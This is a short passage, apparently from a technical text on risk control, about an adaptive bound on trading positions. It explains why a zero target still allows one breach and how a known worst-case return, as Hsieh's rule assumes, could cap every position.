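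Setting the target to zero doesn't produce a hard limit either. The working level can then never rise, so if it starts at zero, the first error lowers it to −η and the bound stays infinite from then on. The method therefore makes at most one error, but that error may be the breach, and the method adjusts only after it happens.

To rule out the first error, a trader has to know the worst possible return in advance, as Hsieh's rule assumes. That return would cap every position, and the trader could still use the adaptive bound to cut positions below the cap whenever recent errors suggested that the market had become more dangerous.
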